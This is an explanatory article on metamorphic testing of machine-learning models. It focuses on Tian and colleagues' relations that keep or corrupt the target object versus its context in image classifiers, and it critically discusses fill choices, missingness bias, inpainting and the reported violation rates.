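# Metamorphic relations for object detection and language models: keeping target features while corrupting context

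## Testing a model without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when the correct output is hard to determine. The tester runs a program on one input, runs it again on a version changed in a known way, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for ordinary programs such as searches and route-finders. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where one family of tests checks whether a model's answer depends on the target it is about or on the surrounding context. The tester corrupts one of these, leaves the other intact, and sees whether the answer changes.

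### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it and judging its output. The judgement comes from a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. A formal specification or an older version of the program can serve as the oracle. When no other oracle is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

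Testers often have no usable oracle. In *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, Chen and Tse (2021) say the oracle problem occurs when no oracle exists or when applying it takes too long. A program that finds the shortest route through a network is a standard example. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metamorphic Testing* that a tester confirming one of its answers by brute force would have to list every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

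Anyone can check an image classifier's answer by looking at the photograph, but people have to be paid to do that, and a model in use receives photographs that nobody has labelled. A deeper problem is that a human label shows only whether the model's answer is right. Testers also need to know what the answer is based on, and they have no answer key for that.

### The sine example

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, explain the method with a piece of school trigonometry. For every number x,

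sin(π + x) = −sin x.

Suppose a program computes sines, and for x = 12 (in radians) it returns −0.5366. Without a trusted table, the tester cannot tell whether that is correct. But the tester can add π to 12, run the program on 15.1416, and check whether the result is +0.5366, within rounding error. Here 12 is the source input and 15.1416 is the follow-up input. The rule relating their outputs, sin(x + π) = −sin(x), is the metamorphic relation. If the program returns 0.5291 on the follow-up input, it violates the relation and therefore has a fault. The tester still does not know which of the two outputs is wrong, or the true value of either.

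In the general form that Chen and colleagues give, a metamorphic relation R covers two or more inputs and the outputs that belong to them:

R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2,

where f is the ideal function. For the test itself, the tester puts the actual program P in the place of f and checks whether R still holds.

The follow-up input may also depend on the first output. The 1998 report gives the example of binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch where the number could be. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and the faulty program skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6. The tester then searches for its two neighbours, 18 and 40, and these searches expose the fault. Chen and colleagues wanted to make use of tests that a program had already passed, because they assumed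 that a defective procedure may still give a correct output. Tests on image models are done for the same reason, since a model may correctly label an object "mouse" because of the desk in the picture.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A classical metamorphic relation is a property that a program must have to be correct, and it follows from the function the program is supposed to compute. For example, sin(π + x) = −sin x for every x, so a sine program that violates this relation is incorrect.

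A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. Suppose a programmer types cosine instead of sine. Because cos(π + x) = −cos x, the program passes the test for sin(π + x) = −sin x on every input, even though nearly all its answers are wrong. A second relation, sin(π − x) = sin x, catches the mistake, because cos(π − x) = −cos x. But a program that computes sin 3x passes both tests. Adding relations narrows the range of faulty programs that can pass, but a short list is unlikely to exclude them all.

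As with all testing, a tester can also try only a finite number of inputs. Chen and Tse note that a test can show that a relation fails somewhere, but not that it holds everywhere. A pass is weak evidence of correctness because the relation requires less than correctness and the tester has checked it on only a sample of inputs. Barr and colleagues accordingly class metamorphic relations as partial oracles, which can determine correctness for only some inputs.

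### Expectations in place of theorems

Unlike the relation for sine, which follows from mathematics, the relation for a model trained on data comes from people, who can be wrong about what the model should do.

*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) lists relations that one would expect a classification algorithm to satisfy, then identifies those it must satisfy. A program that violates one of these necessary relations has a defect. Violating any of the other relations means that the program behaves unexpectedly, but not necessarily that it has a defect.

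One relation on their list seems sensible, but a correct program can violate it. The relation is that if the program assigns a new case to class A, deleting every training example of some other class should not change the answer. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the k training examples most similar to the new case and returns the most common label among them. Suppose k is 7 and the neighbours are three examples of class A, two of class B and two of class C, so the answer is A. If the tester deletes class B, the next two most similar examples replace the deleted neighbours. If both belong to class C, the answer changes to C, by four to three. The program still follows its definition, so the change doesn't indicate a bug. The expectation that the answer would stay the same was not a consequence of the algorithm.

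Testers have even less to deduce a relation from when a neural network labels photographs. No definition of "mouse" can prove that the label must stay the same when the desk is removed, and the network can violate this relation even if its code has no bugs. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about language models, where the method depends on the tester's ability to formalise expectations about behaviour. Chen and Tse also accept relations that express what users expect when the purpose is to validate a system. A violation then means that the model departed from an expectation, and how much we can conclude about the model from it depends on how sound the expectation was and exactly how the tester changed the input.

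### Target features and context

A classifier might label a photograph of a computer mouse on a desk as "mouse". The pixels that show the mouse are the target features, which the classifier should base its answer on. Everything else in the picture (the desk top, a keyboard, the edge of a monitor) is context. Tian and colleagues, whose first example is also a photograph of a mouse, built two relations on this division.

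The preserving relation is that the model should give the same answer when the tester keeps the target features and corrupts the context. The corrupting relation is that the model should give a different answer, or the same answer with less certainty, when the tester corrupts the target features and keeps the context.

The fill is whatever the tester puts in place of the removed part. It may be a flat grey patch, another background or, in text, an invented word.

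Each relation catches failures that the other misses. A classifier that returns "mouse" for every picture, always with the same probability, satisfies the preserving relation, and only the corrupting relation exposes it. A classifier whose label changes with any disturbance passes under the corrupting relation but fails under the preserving one. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* applies the same reasoning to text. It pairs an edit that must leave the correct answer alone, such as an added clause stating that all quantities are exactly as given, with an edit that should change it, such as a reversed comparison. A tester who made only the first kind of edit would miss a model that ignores changes to the conditions and reproduces a memorised result.

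These relations differ from the more familiar tests, in which the tester blurs or rotates a whole photograph, or adds artificial fog, and expects the label to stay the same. Such tests measure robustness, which is how well the model handles a degraded or unusual picture. They can't show whether the model relies on the mouse or the desk around it, because fog obscures both. If the label changes from "mouse" to "remote control", the fog may have hidden features of either one that the model was using. If the label stays, the model could still be using either, since both remain faintly visible. Separating the two requires an edit confined to one region, which is why Tian and colleagues call their alterations regional and more targeted than those of earlier work.

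### What the models return

Both relations speak of "the same answer", and what that can mean depends on the form of the output.

An image classifier returns a probability for each label it knows. In single-label classification, the probabilities add up to 1 and the answer is the label with the highest one, so two answers are the same if their top labels match. In multi-label classification, the probabilities need not add up to 1, and the answer is the set of all labels at or above a threshold, usually 0.5. Tian and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 0.8 for "person", 0.7 for "airplane", 0.2 for "motorcycle" and 0.6 for "car", so its answer is person, airplane and car. Two such answers are the same only if the sets match completely. In both kinds of classification, the probabilities let a tester see when a model still gives the same label but with less certainty.

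An object detector also locates the objects in an image. It returns a list of detection records, each with a rectangular box, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the photograph of the desk, the list might hold one record for the mouse, with confidence 0.91, and one for the keyboard, with confidence 0.84. Detectors usually produce many low-confidence candidates as well, and the user sets a confidence threshold below which the software drops them. A small change in confidence can therefore remove a record from the list. With the threshold at 0.5, for example, a record disappears if its confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

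Two boxes that mark the same object are rarely identical to the pixel. The usual measure of their agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the second is 20 pixels to the right of the first, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. If the second box is also 20 pixels lower, the shared area shrinks to 80 × 80 = 6,400, the combined area grows to 13,600, and the IoU drops to about 0.47. Under the common rule that boxes match when their IoU is at least 0.5, only the first pair matches.

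To judge whether a detector has given "the same answer", a tester must at least decide which records to compare, how closely their boxes must agree, and whether a change in confidence counts. The tester can't simply require identical lists of records, because the edit may remove objects. If the tester keeps the mouse and paints over the rest of the desk, the record for the keyboard should disappear.

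A language model also returns probabilities, but for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats until the passage is complete. With some models, the tester instead replaces a word with a mask token, and the model returns probabilities for the words that could go there. With either kind, a developer can add a final step that turns the output into one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

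When a language model outputs labels, comparing them is as easy as with images. Free text is harder to compare because different strings, such as "Paris" and "The answer is Paris", can give the same answer. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model may also produce different texts from the same prompt, so a difference between the source and follow-up outputs proves little by itself.

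Manino and colleagues found three kinds of output comparison in the literature on testing language models:

- equivalence, which for a classifier means the same predicted class and for text, in rarer cases, the same wording;
- similarity, which means that a score of likeness between two outputs exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses from knowledge of the subject;
- order, which means that some score is higher for one output than for the other.

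The preserving relation requires the two outputs to be equivalent, or similar where exact equivalence is too strict. The corrupting relation requires them not to be equivalent, or requires an order between their scores, such as lower certainty after the corruption. Similarity can be misleading when it is computed in a common way, which is to represent each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. This method can rate "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" as similar, even though they contradict each other.

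### Content words and function words

A photograph has an object and a background. For text, the nearest equivalent that testers have tried is a division of the vocabulary. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs, and they carry most of what a sentence is about. Function words are articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, and they mainly show how the content words fit together. Most lists of function words also include negation and quantifiers, such as "not", "all" and "no". In this sentence the content words are in bold:

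The **nurse** **quietly** **gave** the **old** **letter** to her **brother**, but he did not **open** it.

Seven of the sixteen words are content words. A reader who saw only those seven would know that the sentence is about a nurse, a letter and a brother, and would probably guess that somebody opened the letter. The word "not" rules this out, but the division assigns it to the background.

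## The two relations as defined for image classification

Tian and colleagues published their method in *Empirical Software Engineering* in June 2021. They call the corrupting relation MR-1 and the preserving relation MR-2. The preprint, *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), uses the opposite numbering, so MR-1 there is the preserving relation.

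Tian and colleagues start from images that a model labels correctly, and test whether the label came from the object. They don't start from images the model gets wrong because the tester has to keep or paint over the labelled object, and a photograph of a mouse that the model labels "teapot" contains no teapot.

### Making the follow-up images

The tester first divides the picture into target and context. In single-label classification, the target is the labelled object. In multi-label classification, it is all the labelled objects together. If a photograph has the labels "person", "motorcycle" and "airplane", all three objects form the target and the rest of the scene is context. A model may recognise the motorcycle by the rider sitting on it, but the tester can't detect this because both objects are kept or removed together. Tian and colleagues mention testing one label at a time, but leave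 it to later work.

The boundary between target and context comes from the dataset's annotations. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels, has bounding boxes. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, has masks, which trace the outline of each object. A box around a mouse includes some of the desk, so the preserving edit leaves a little context in place. A mask covers only the object, but painting over the object leaves a silhouette, and a black patch in the shape of an aeroplane may still look like one. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect its influence to be limited, because other researchers had found that classifiers depend more on texture than on shape. They suggest adding random padding around the outline.

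The tester then paints over one of the two regions in solid black, grey (127 on the 0 to 255 scale for each of red, green and blue) or white. Each photograph yields six follow-up images. Three have the object painted over, for the corrupting relation, and three have everything else painted over, for the preserving relation.

Tian and colleagues used flat colours, despite their unnatural look, for two reasons. First, it is hard to measure how badly an edit has damaged an object, and without that measurement a tester can't say how much the output should change. Painting over the whole region avoids this problem by hiding the object completely. Second, another object or a pattern would bring features of its own, which could change the label. They also tried inpainting, in which a second neural network fills the hole with plausible scenery, but the program they used, DeepFill, left visible traces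 of a pitcher it was supposed to erase and needed about 15 seconds per image.

Later experiments support the second reason. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects onto real backgrounds from other photographs and compared the results with the same objects on flat grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy for aeroplanes was 51 percentage points lower on buildings than on grey. None of the 64 combinations of object and background raised accuracy by more than 1.3 points. Grey is therefore a mild fill compared with real backgrounds. The choice of neutral fill also seems to matter little on average. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed cut-out objects on black, white and random noise, and accuracy varied little among the three.

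A flat colour can still mislead a model on a particular image, as when white might pass for snow. Tian and colleagues therefore count a violation only if the outputs violate the relation for at least two of the three colours. They also tried fifteen colours on one model and judged three to be enough.

### Comparing the answers

For the preserving relation, the tester compares only labels. Let x be the source image, x′ the follow-up image, and l(x) the label to which the model gives the highest probability. The preserving relation holds if

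l(x′) = l(x).

In multi-label classification, the tester compares the sets of labels in the same way. The tester ignores the model's certainty in both cases. If the probability of "mouse" falls from 0.95 to 0.20 when the desk disappears, the model still passes as long as no other label has more than 0.20.

The corrupting relation also involves certainty, C. It holds if

l(x′) ≠ l(x), or l(x′) = l(x) and C(x′) < C(x).

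In single-label classification, certainty is the smallest gap between the probability of the label l and that of any other label j:

C(x) = min |pₗ − pⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ l.

Because l is the label with the highest probability, this is simply the distance between first place and second.

Suppose a classifier gives the photograph of the desk 0.70 for "mouse" and 0.20 for "keyboard", with the rest spread thinly over other labels. Its certainty is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The tester paints over the mouse in each of the three colours and gets these invented results:

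| Fill | "mouse" | "keyboard" (second place) | Certainty | Corrupting relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (source image) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
| black | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | holds |
| grey | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | violated |
| white | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 | violated |

Two of the three fills produce a violation, so this answer is counted as a violation by majority vote. With the grey fill, the formula gives a higher certainty even though the probability of "mouse" went down, as it should when the mouse disappears. The probability of "keyboard" went down further, which widened the gap that the formula uses to measure certainty.

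The condition is also lenient, because a model violates it only if the label stays the same and the certainty does not fall. If all three fills had left the label at "mouse" and reduced the certainty from 0.50 to 0.49, the model would have passed, even though the picture no longer contained a mouse.

In multi-label classification, the probabilities do not compete with each other, so the gap between two of them says nothing about certainty. Tian and colleagues instead treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. If the model gives the label probability p, its certainty about that label is

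|p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|,

which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. They count the whole answer as less certain only if the certainty of every label in it falls. Suppose the answer is "person" and "airplane" both before and after the edit. The probability of "person" falls from 0.80 to 0.60, while that of "airplane" rises from 0.70 to 0.72. The small rise for "airplane" is enough to make this a violation.

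### How often the classifiers violated the relations

Tian and colleagues tested 18 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from the Keras library on the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set, and three multi-label classifiers on the 40,504-image COCO validation set. The ImageNet classifiers date from 2014 to 2018, so the results reflect models from that period.

| Classifiers | Correct answers that violate the preserving relation | Correct answers that violate the corrupting relation |
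|---|---|---|
| 18 on ImageNet | 8.79–18.83% | 0.63–2.00% |
| 3 on COCO | 24.38–34.91% | 4.71–5.49% |

NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the 18 models, has the lowest violation rate for the preserving relation on ImageNet, at 8.79%. This figure comes from the article's table and matches 3,634 violations among about 41,340 correct answers; the 9.79% in the article's text is an error. MobileNet, the least accurate model, has the highest rate, at 18.83%. For the corrupting relation the two models swap places, with MobileNet at 0.63% and NASNetLarge at 2.00%.

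The corrupting rates count only the cases in which a classifier kept the label and its certainty did not fall, so these classifiers may keep the label after the object is removed more often than the low rates suggest. Bersch and colleagues erased the objects from ImageNet photographs with a supervised inpainting tool, and six classifiers still picked the correct one of 1,000 labels for 13.3% of the images on average. Unlike the earlier study, they filled the holes with scenery and counted all images, including those that a model got wrong at the start. Even so, 13.3% is far above 2%, and a plausible reason is that a model often keeps the label with reduced certainty, which satisfies the corrupting relation.

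The comparison is stricter on COCO, so the higher violation rates there are not good evidence that multi-label classifiers depend more on context. Under the preserving relation, the whole answer counts as a violation if even one label crosses the threshold in either direction. Under the corrupting relation, if the set of labels stays the same, one label whose certainty does not fall is enough for a violation. The annotations also differ, with masks on COCO and boxes on ImageNet.

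Tian and colleagues also checked whether the same images produce violations in every model. Of the ImageNet images with at least one preserving violation, 31.8% produced it in only one of the 18 models. For the corrupting relation, the share was 43.7%. Fewer than 2.7% of the images produced violations in all 18. They conclude that the models, rather than the images, are probably at fault. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because an image can produce violations in all 18 models only if all 18 first label it correctly. A poorly drawn box might also change some models' predictions and fall just short of changing others. Still, the figures make it unlikely that a small set of defective images accounts for most violations.

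### What the manual check measured

If an annotation is wrong, the edit does not do what the tester intended. To find out how often this happened, two graduate students examined random samples of the violations by three ImageNet classifiers and one COCO classifier. They compared each source image with its follow-up images and judged whether the target object was completely gone, for a corrupting violation, or still there, for a preserving one. They worked separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.955 (1 is complete agreement).

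| Sample | Corrupting violations with a sound edit | Preserving violations with a sound edit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, three models | 64.1% (419 of 654) | 96.4% (1,030 of 1,069) |
| COCO, one model | 78.2% (215 of 275) | 86.5% (308 of 356) |

Tian and colleagues call these percentages the precision of their method, meaning the share of reported "unreliable inferences" that really are unreliable. But the students judged only whether the tester had built the follow-up image correctly, not what the model had used to reach its answer. The 96.4% means that in nearly all the sampled preserving violations, the object was still visible and the label changed anyway. The label may have changed because the model relied on the desk, or because a mouse on flat grey is unlike anything in its training data, and the 96.4% does not distinguish between these causes.

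The check also covered only violations, so it can't show how many answers relied on the background without violating either relation. Tian and colleagues say they did not measure such misses.

The preprint reports a check that came closer to the question of what the model used. Tian and colleagues scored each answer by how well the correct label survived changes to the background and how far it fell when the object was removed. They chose 100 images that one classifier had labelled correctly with high probability but low scores, and used LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output, to explain each answer. Five undergraduates then rated how problematic each answer was. After ratings that the students were unsure about were removed, 80 images remained, and 49 of them were rated problematic by at least one student. More than three students objected to 53.8%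 of the answers with scores below 0.1, compared with 5.6% of those with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The score and LIME therefore tend to agree about which answers are suspect. But LIME also works by hiding parts of a picture and recording how the output changes, so an unnatural fill could mislead both methods in the same way.

Most of the faulty edits in the later check arose because ImageNet's annotators had often drawn a box around only one of several objects of the same class. In one photograph labelled "confectionery", the box surrounds a single sweet among many. The tester paints over that sweet, but the others stay visible, so the model still correctly predicts "confectionery". This explains 181 of the 235 corrupting violations on ImageNet that the students did not confirm. Another 32 came from boxes that covered only part of the object, such as one that left out the upper half of a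 drilling platform. Four images had both faults. On COCO the two causes were about equally common.

Extra objects do not invalidate the preserving test, because the model only has to recognise one intact object. This is why the test's edits were sound much more often on ImageNet. The failures there came from boxes that were too small. In one picture labelled "car wheel", the preserved region contained the centre of the wheel but not the whole tyre.

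The corrupting rates therefore need to be corrected. If 65.0% of NASNetLarge's corrupting violations had sound edits, as in its sample, its rate falls from 2.00% to about 1.3% of correct answers. For MobileNet, with 63.8%, the rate falls from 0.63% to about 0.4%.

### Object size, accuracy and training

Tian and colleagues noticed that the images most models failed on often showed balls, which are tiny compared with the players and sports equipment. They sorted the images by how much of the picture the target fills, and found that violations of both relations are more common when it fills less. They suspect that models extract features from the background when the object is small, and they advise particular care when it fills less than 30% of the picture.

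That explanation is reasonable, but the edits also change with object size. When the object fills 5% of the picture, the preserving edit turns the other 95% into flat colour, and the follow-up image no longer resembles a photograph. The corrupting edit alters only the 5%, so a model's certainty may hardly change, and even a slight increase counts as a violation. Either effect would produce more violations for small objects even if the models used small and large objects in the same way.

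More accurate classifiers had fewer preserving violations. Across the 18 ImageNet models, the correlation between accuracy and the preserving rate is −0.901, where −1 would put every point on a falling straight line. The fitted rate drops by about 7.9 percentage points for every 10-point increase in accuracy. A classifier that recognises objects well can presumably recognise them in strange surroundings too. However, the models are not all independent cases, since six are versions of ResNet and three are versions of DenseNet.

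For the corrupting relation, the correlation is 0.702, so more accurate models tended to have more violations. This finding depends heavily on the two most accurate models, InceptionResNetV2 and NASNetLarge, which had violation rates of 1.71% and 2.00%, while most of the others had rates between 0.6% and 1.3%. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published figures falls to about 0.38. Even when they are included, the effect is small, and the violation rate rises by less than one percentage point for every 10 points of accuracy.

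To see whether training reduces violations, Tian and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, three times each. They measured both violation rates every five epochs (passes through the training images). The preserving rate fell sharply at first and the corrupting rate fell slightly, then both levelled off as accuracy stopped improving. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the correct label, and a helpful background makes that easier, so nothing in the procedure pushes the rates to zero.

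### Dropping the violating images

Tian and colleagues think violations bias model evaluations, and they advise developers to remove the violating images before comparing accuracies. To measure the effect, they also applied the tests to wrong answers, using all the annotated objects in the picture as the target. They then calculated each model's accuracy with and without the images on which it violated a relation. Removing violations of the preserving relation raised accuracy by an average of 8.84 percentage points for the ImageNet models and by 13.79 to 26.95 points for the COCO models. Removing violations of the corrupting relation raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.31 points.

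The advice to remove violating images does not hold up well. Removing them raises accuracy because they are harder to classify, so the test becomes easier. The 18 ImageNet models labelled only 41% to 49% of their preserving violators correctly, against 82% to 88% of the other images. When a model's top label scores only slightly above the others, it is more likely to be wrong and also more likely to change when the surroundings do.

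The comparison between models suffers more because each model violates the relation on different images and is therefore tested on a different set. The models with the most violations skip the most images. The third column of this table gives the share of images that each model skips, calculated from the three accuracies that Tian and colleagues report for it. The last column gives the share of all 50,000 images for which the model both predicts the correct label and satisfies the preserving relation.

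| Model | Accuracy on all images | Images dropped | Accuracy after dropping | Correct and passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 70.3% | 30.9% | 82.7% | 57.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.2% | 29.0% | 82.1% | 58.3% |
| VGG19 | 71.3% | 26.7% | 81.8% | 60.0% |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 26.3% | 82.0% | 60.5% |
| NASNetLarge | 82.7% | 14.7% | 88.4% | 75.4% |

MobileNet has the lowest accuracy of all 18 models and the highest rate of preserving violations. When the violating images are removed, its accuracy overtakes that of MobileNetV2, VGG16 and VGG19, because nearly a third of its images are no longer counted. A developer who followed the advice would choose MobileNet over these three models, even though they had higher accuracy before the removal and have lower rates of preserving violations.

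Li raises the same objection in a related setting, the search for the backgrounds that lower accuracy most. If the search is repeated for each classifier, each one gets a different test set, so their accuracies can't be compared. Li therefore chooses the hard backgrounds once, using one group of classifiers, and then gives the same test to the others.

A simple alternative for a developer who wants to account for violations is to keep every image and report the violation rate beside the accuracy. The last column of the table combines the two in a single figure without making the test easier for any model, and it puts MobileNet back in last place.

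### Newer classifiers

The closest recent equivalent to the preserving test is an experiment by Bersch and colleagues on 35 classifiers, including vision transformers, which have replaced the older networks in many uses, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Placing the objects alone on black, white or noise reduced accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. For a model that starts at 80%, a loss of 12 points means that at least 15% of its correct answers became wrong, which is within the range that Tian and colleagues found for the older models. Unlike Tian and colleagues, Bersch and colleagues cut the objects out by mask, which removes the strip of context that a box leaves, and compared overall accuracies without a vote on each image. Still, their results give no sign that the problem has disappeared.

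How much the background matters seems to depend on how a classifier reaches its answer. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares a large version of CLIP with a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to classify images. The diffusion classifier reconstructs the image under each candidate label, adds up the errors over all the pixels, and picks the label with the smallest total. Removing the background hardly changed CLIP's accuracy, which was 97.52% on the unaltered images and 97.14% without the background. The diffusion classifier reached only 81.30% without the background, less than it did on the unaltered images, possibly because its total covers every pixel and a large background can therefore outweigh the object.

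## What a violation or a pass shows about the features a model used

Tian and colleagues call an answer that violates either relation an "unreliable inference", by which they mean that the model reached the label mainly through features outside the object. To draw that conclusion from a violation of the preserving relation, a tester has to assume four things:

- The marked region contains all the target features.
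- The edit takes away context and nothing else.
- The fill adds nothing that the model reacts to.
- A good model would not need the context to give the right label.

If any of these is false for a particular photograph, the label can change even though the model used the object as it should.

### Whether the edit separates the object from its surroundings

A box that is too small cuts off part of the target, such as the tyre of the car wheel. The manual check suggests that this is rare in the ImageNet violations. It is harder to decide whether a shadow, a reflection or the cable of the mouse counts as part of the target. Annotators usually outline only the solid object, so a model that recognises a mouse partly by its cable may fail the test because the annotator left the cable out.

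Even with a perfect mask, the edit can damage the object it is supposed to keep. People and networks detect an edge only where the object contrasts with the background, so a white mouse cut out and placed on white loses most of its outline. Voting over three background colours handles this well, because the mouse keeps its outline on black and on grey.

Voting doesn't help with size, because every fill removes the surroundings that size is judged against. Size is a property of the object, but in a photograph it is often visible only by comparison. A toy car and a real one, for example, may look alike in a close-up without their surroundings. The balls that Tian and colleagues noticed among the most frequent violators may be another example, since a plain white ball on a flat background could be almost any size.

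### What the fill adds

The comparison of three colours with fifteen shows how much the fill can matter. Tian and colleagues ran it on VGG16, adding twelve colours such as red, lime and purple to the original three. An answer now counted as a violation if at least eight of the fifteen follow-up images violated the relation. These are the results for the preserving relation:

| | Violation with 15 colours | No violation with 15 colours |
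|---|---|---|
| Violation with 3 colours | 5,145 | 249 |
| No violation with 3 colours | 1,467 | 28,773 |

A chi-square test showed a strong association between the two sets of verdicts (0.835, where 1 would be perfect), which was the basis for settling on three colours. However, the association was bound to be strong, because the three colours are among the fifteen and most answers pass either way. The three-colour version flags 5,394 answers (15.1%) as violations, and the fifteen-colour version flags 6,612 (18.6%). The two versions disagreed on a quarter of the 6,861 answers that at least one of them flagged. The object and the missing context were the same in both versions, so for these answers the label must have changed with some colours and not with others, which loss of context alone can't explain.

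The 5,145 answers that both versions flagged are better evidence, but they don't rule out an effect that all the colours share. Each colour replaces scenery with a large uniform area, which is unusual in a photograph.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out more and more small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the labels from ResNet-50, an architecture that Tian and colleagues also tested. With half the patches gone, the predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels had little to do with the old ones. A model that has only lost evidence should choose a similar label, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. A switch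 to "crossword puzzle" suggests that the model is responding to the black squares, a distortion that Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

For comparison, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes each as a separate token, so they could leave out the missing patches without filling the gaps. The transformer mostly kept its original label, even with large parts of the picture missing. The two networks differ in other ways too, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. ResNet-50 changed its labels much less readily after it was retrained on pictures with half the patches blacked out. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to manage with less of the picture, but much of it probably came from familiarity with black patches.

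These results don't carry over directly to the preserving test, because its edit puts a plain border around one intact region, while scattered black squares form a pattern. The 18 ImageNet classifiers kept most of their correct labels after this edit, even though it removes more than a quarter of the picture whenever the target fills less than three quarters. So the bias must be much weaker for a plain border, but it could still explain a good part of the label changes.

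Missingness bias also affects LIME, which further weakens the check in the 2019 preprint. Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the explanations agreed with one another only slightly more than random ones would.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer trained on brain scans. The model correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but changed the label to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Its labels drifted towards "healthy" in general under masking, even when the masks avoided the central area where tumours were most likely. The changed label violates the preserving relation, but it does not by itself show that the model had relied on the tissue around the tumour.

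The researchers measure this drift by comparing how often the model gives each label before and after masking. If p is the share of unmasked images with a given label and q the share of masked images with it, the bias is

Σ q log(q/p), summed over all labels.

The result is 0 if the shares stay the same. If a model labels half the scans "tumor" before masking and a fifth afterwards, the result is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

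A tester can look for the same drift among the violations. If a few unrelated labels replace most of the correct ones, the fill is the likely cause. If "mouse" usually turns into "remote control" or another lookalike, loss of context is more plausible. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the formula and hide a fill effect, so the individual changes are worth checking too.

Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction. They multiply the model's output scores by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing both so that the corrected label for a masked input matches the model's label for the original. This reduced the bias for scans, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. But applying the correction before a preserving test would be a mistake, because the correction is fitted to produce the agreement that the test checks. For example, a model that recognises wolves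 by snow might label a wolf "husky" when the snow is masked. The correction could learn to favour "wolf" whenever part of the picture is missing, and the violations would disappear although the model still relied on snow.

A perfect fill would remove all the information from a region and still leave a picture that resembles the training data. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared eleven fills, including noise, single colours and shuffled pixels, and found none that did both. In general, the more information a fill removed, the further the picture moved from anything in the training data, as measured inside the network. When they gave models images made only of fill, the models confidently predicted some class for most fills.

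The image that counts as empty also differs between models. Picard and colleagues adjusted an image until the signals reaching a network's last layer were close to zero, and the resulting images looked very different from one network to another. The same grey fill might therefore be nearly neutral for NASNetLarge but resemble some object for MobileNet, which could explain part of the difference between their violation rates.

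*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours inpainting because plausible content keeps the edited picture close to real ones. But inpainting can put back what the tester meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the tester removes the snow, the generator paints new snow, so the model still predicts "husky" and passes the preserving test. Under the corrupting relation, the object itself can return. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that LaMa, an inpainting network, can reconstruct the hidden object from traces left at the edge of the hole. Its remedy is to widen the hole by a few pixels.

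The preserving edit is especially hard for a generator because it usually has to replace most of the picture. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) prompts a generator to change a picture so that it shows the classifier's second-choice class. The method replaces at most half the picture, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. A generator that isn't prompted for another class may do this less often, but a preserving edit still has to replace more than half the picture whenever the target fills less than half.

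The best safeguard is to use fills that have little in common and look for violations that occur with all of them. Tian and colleagues came closest to this in their 2019 preprint, using 25 preserving edits that placed the object on grey and on twelve other backgrounds, either pasted or blended in. If the label changes on all of them, the change is hard to attribute to one fill. However, real backgrounds add features of their own.

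### When the surroundings are evidence

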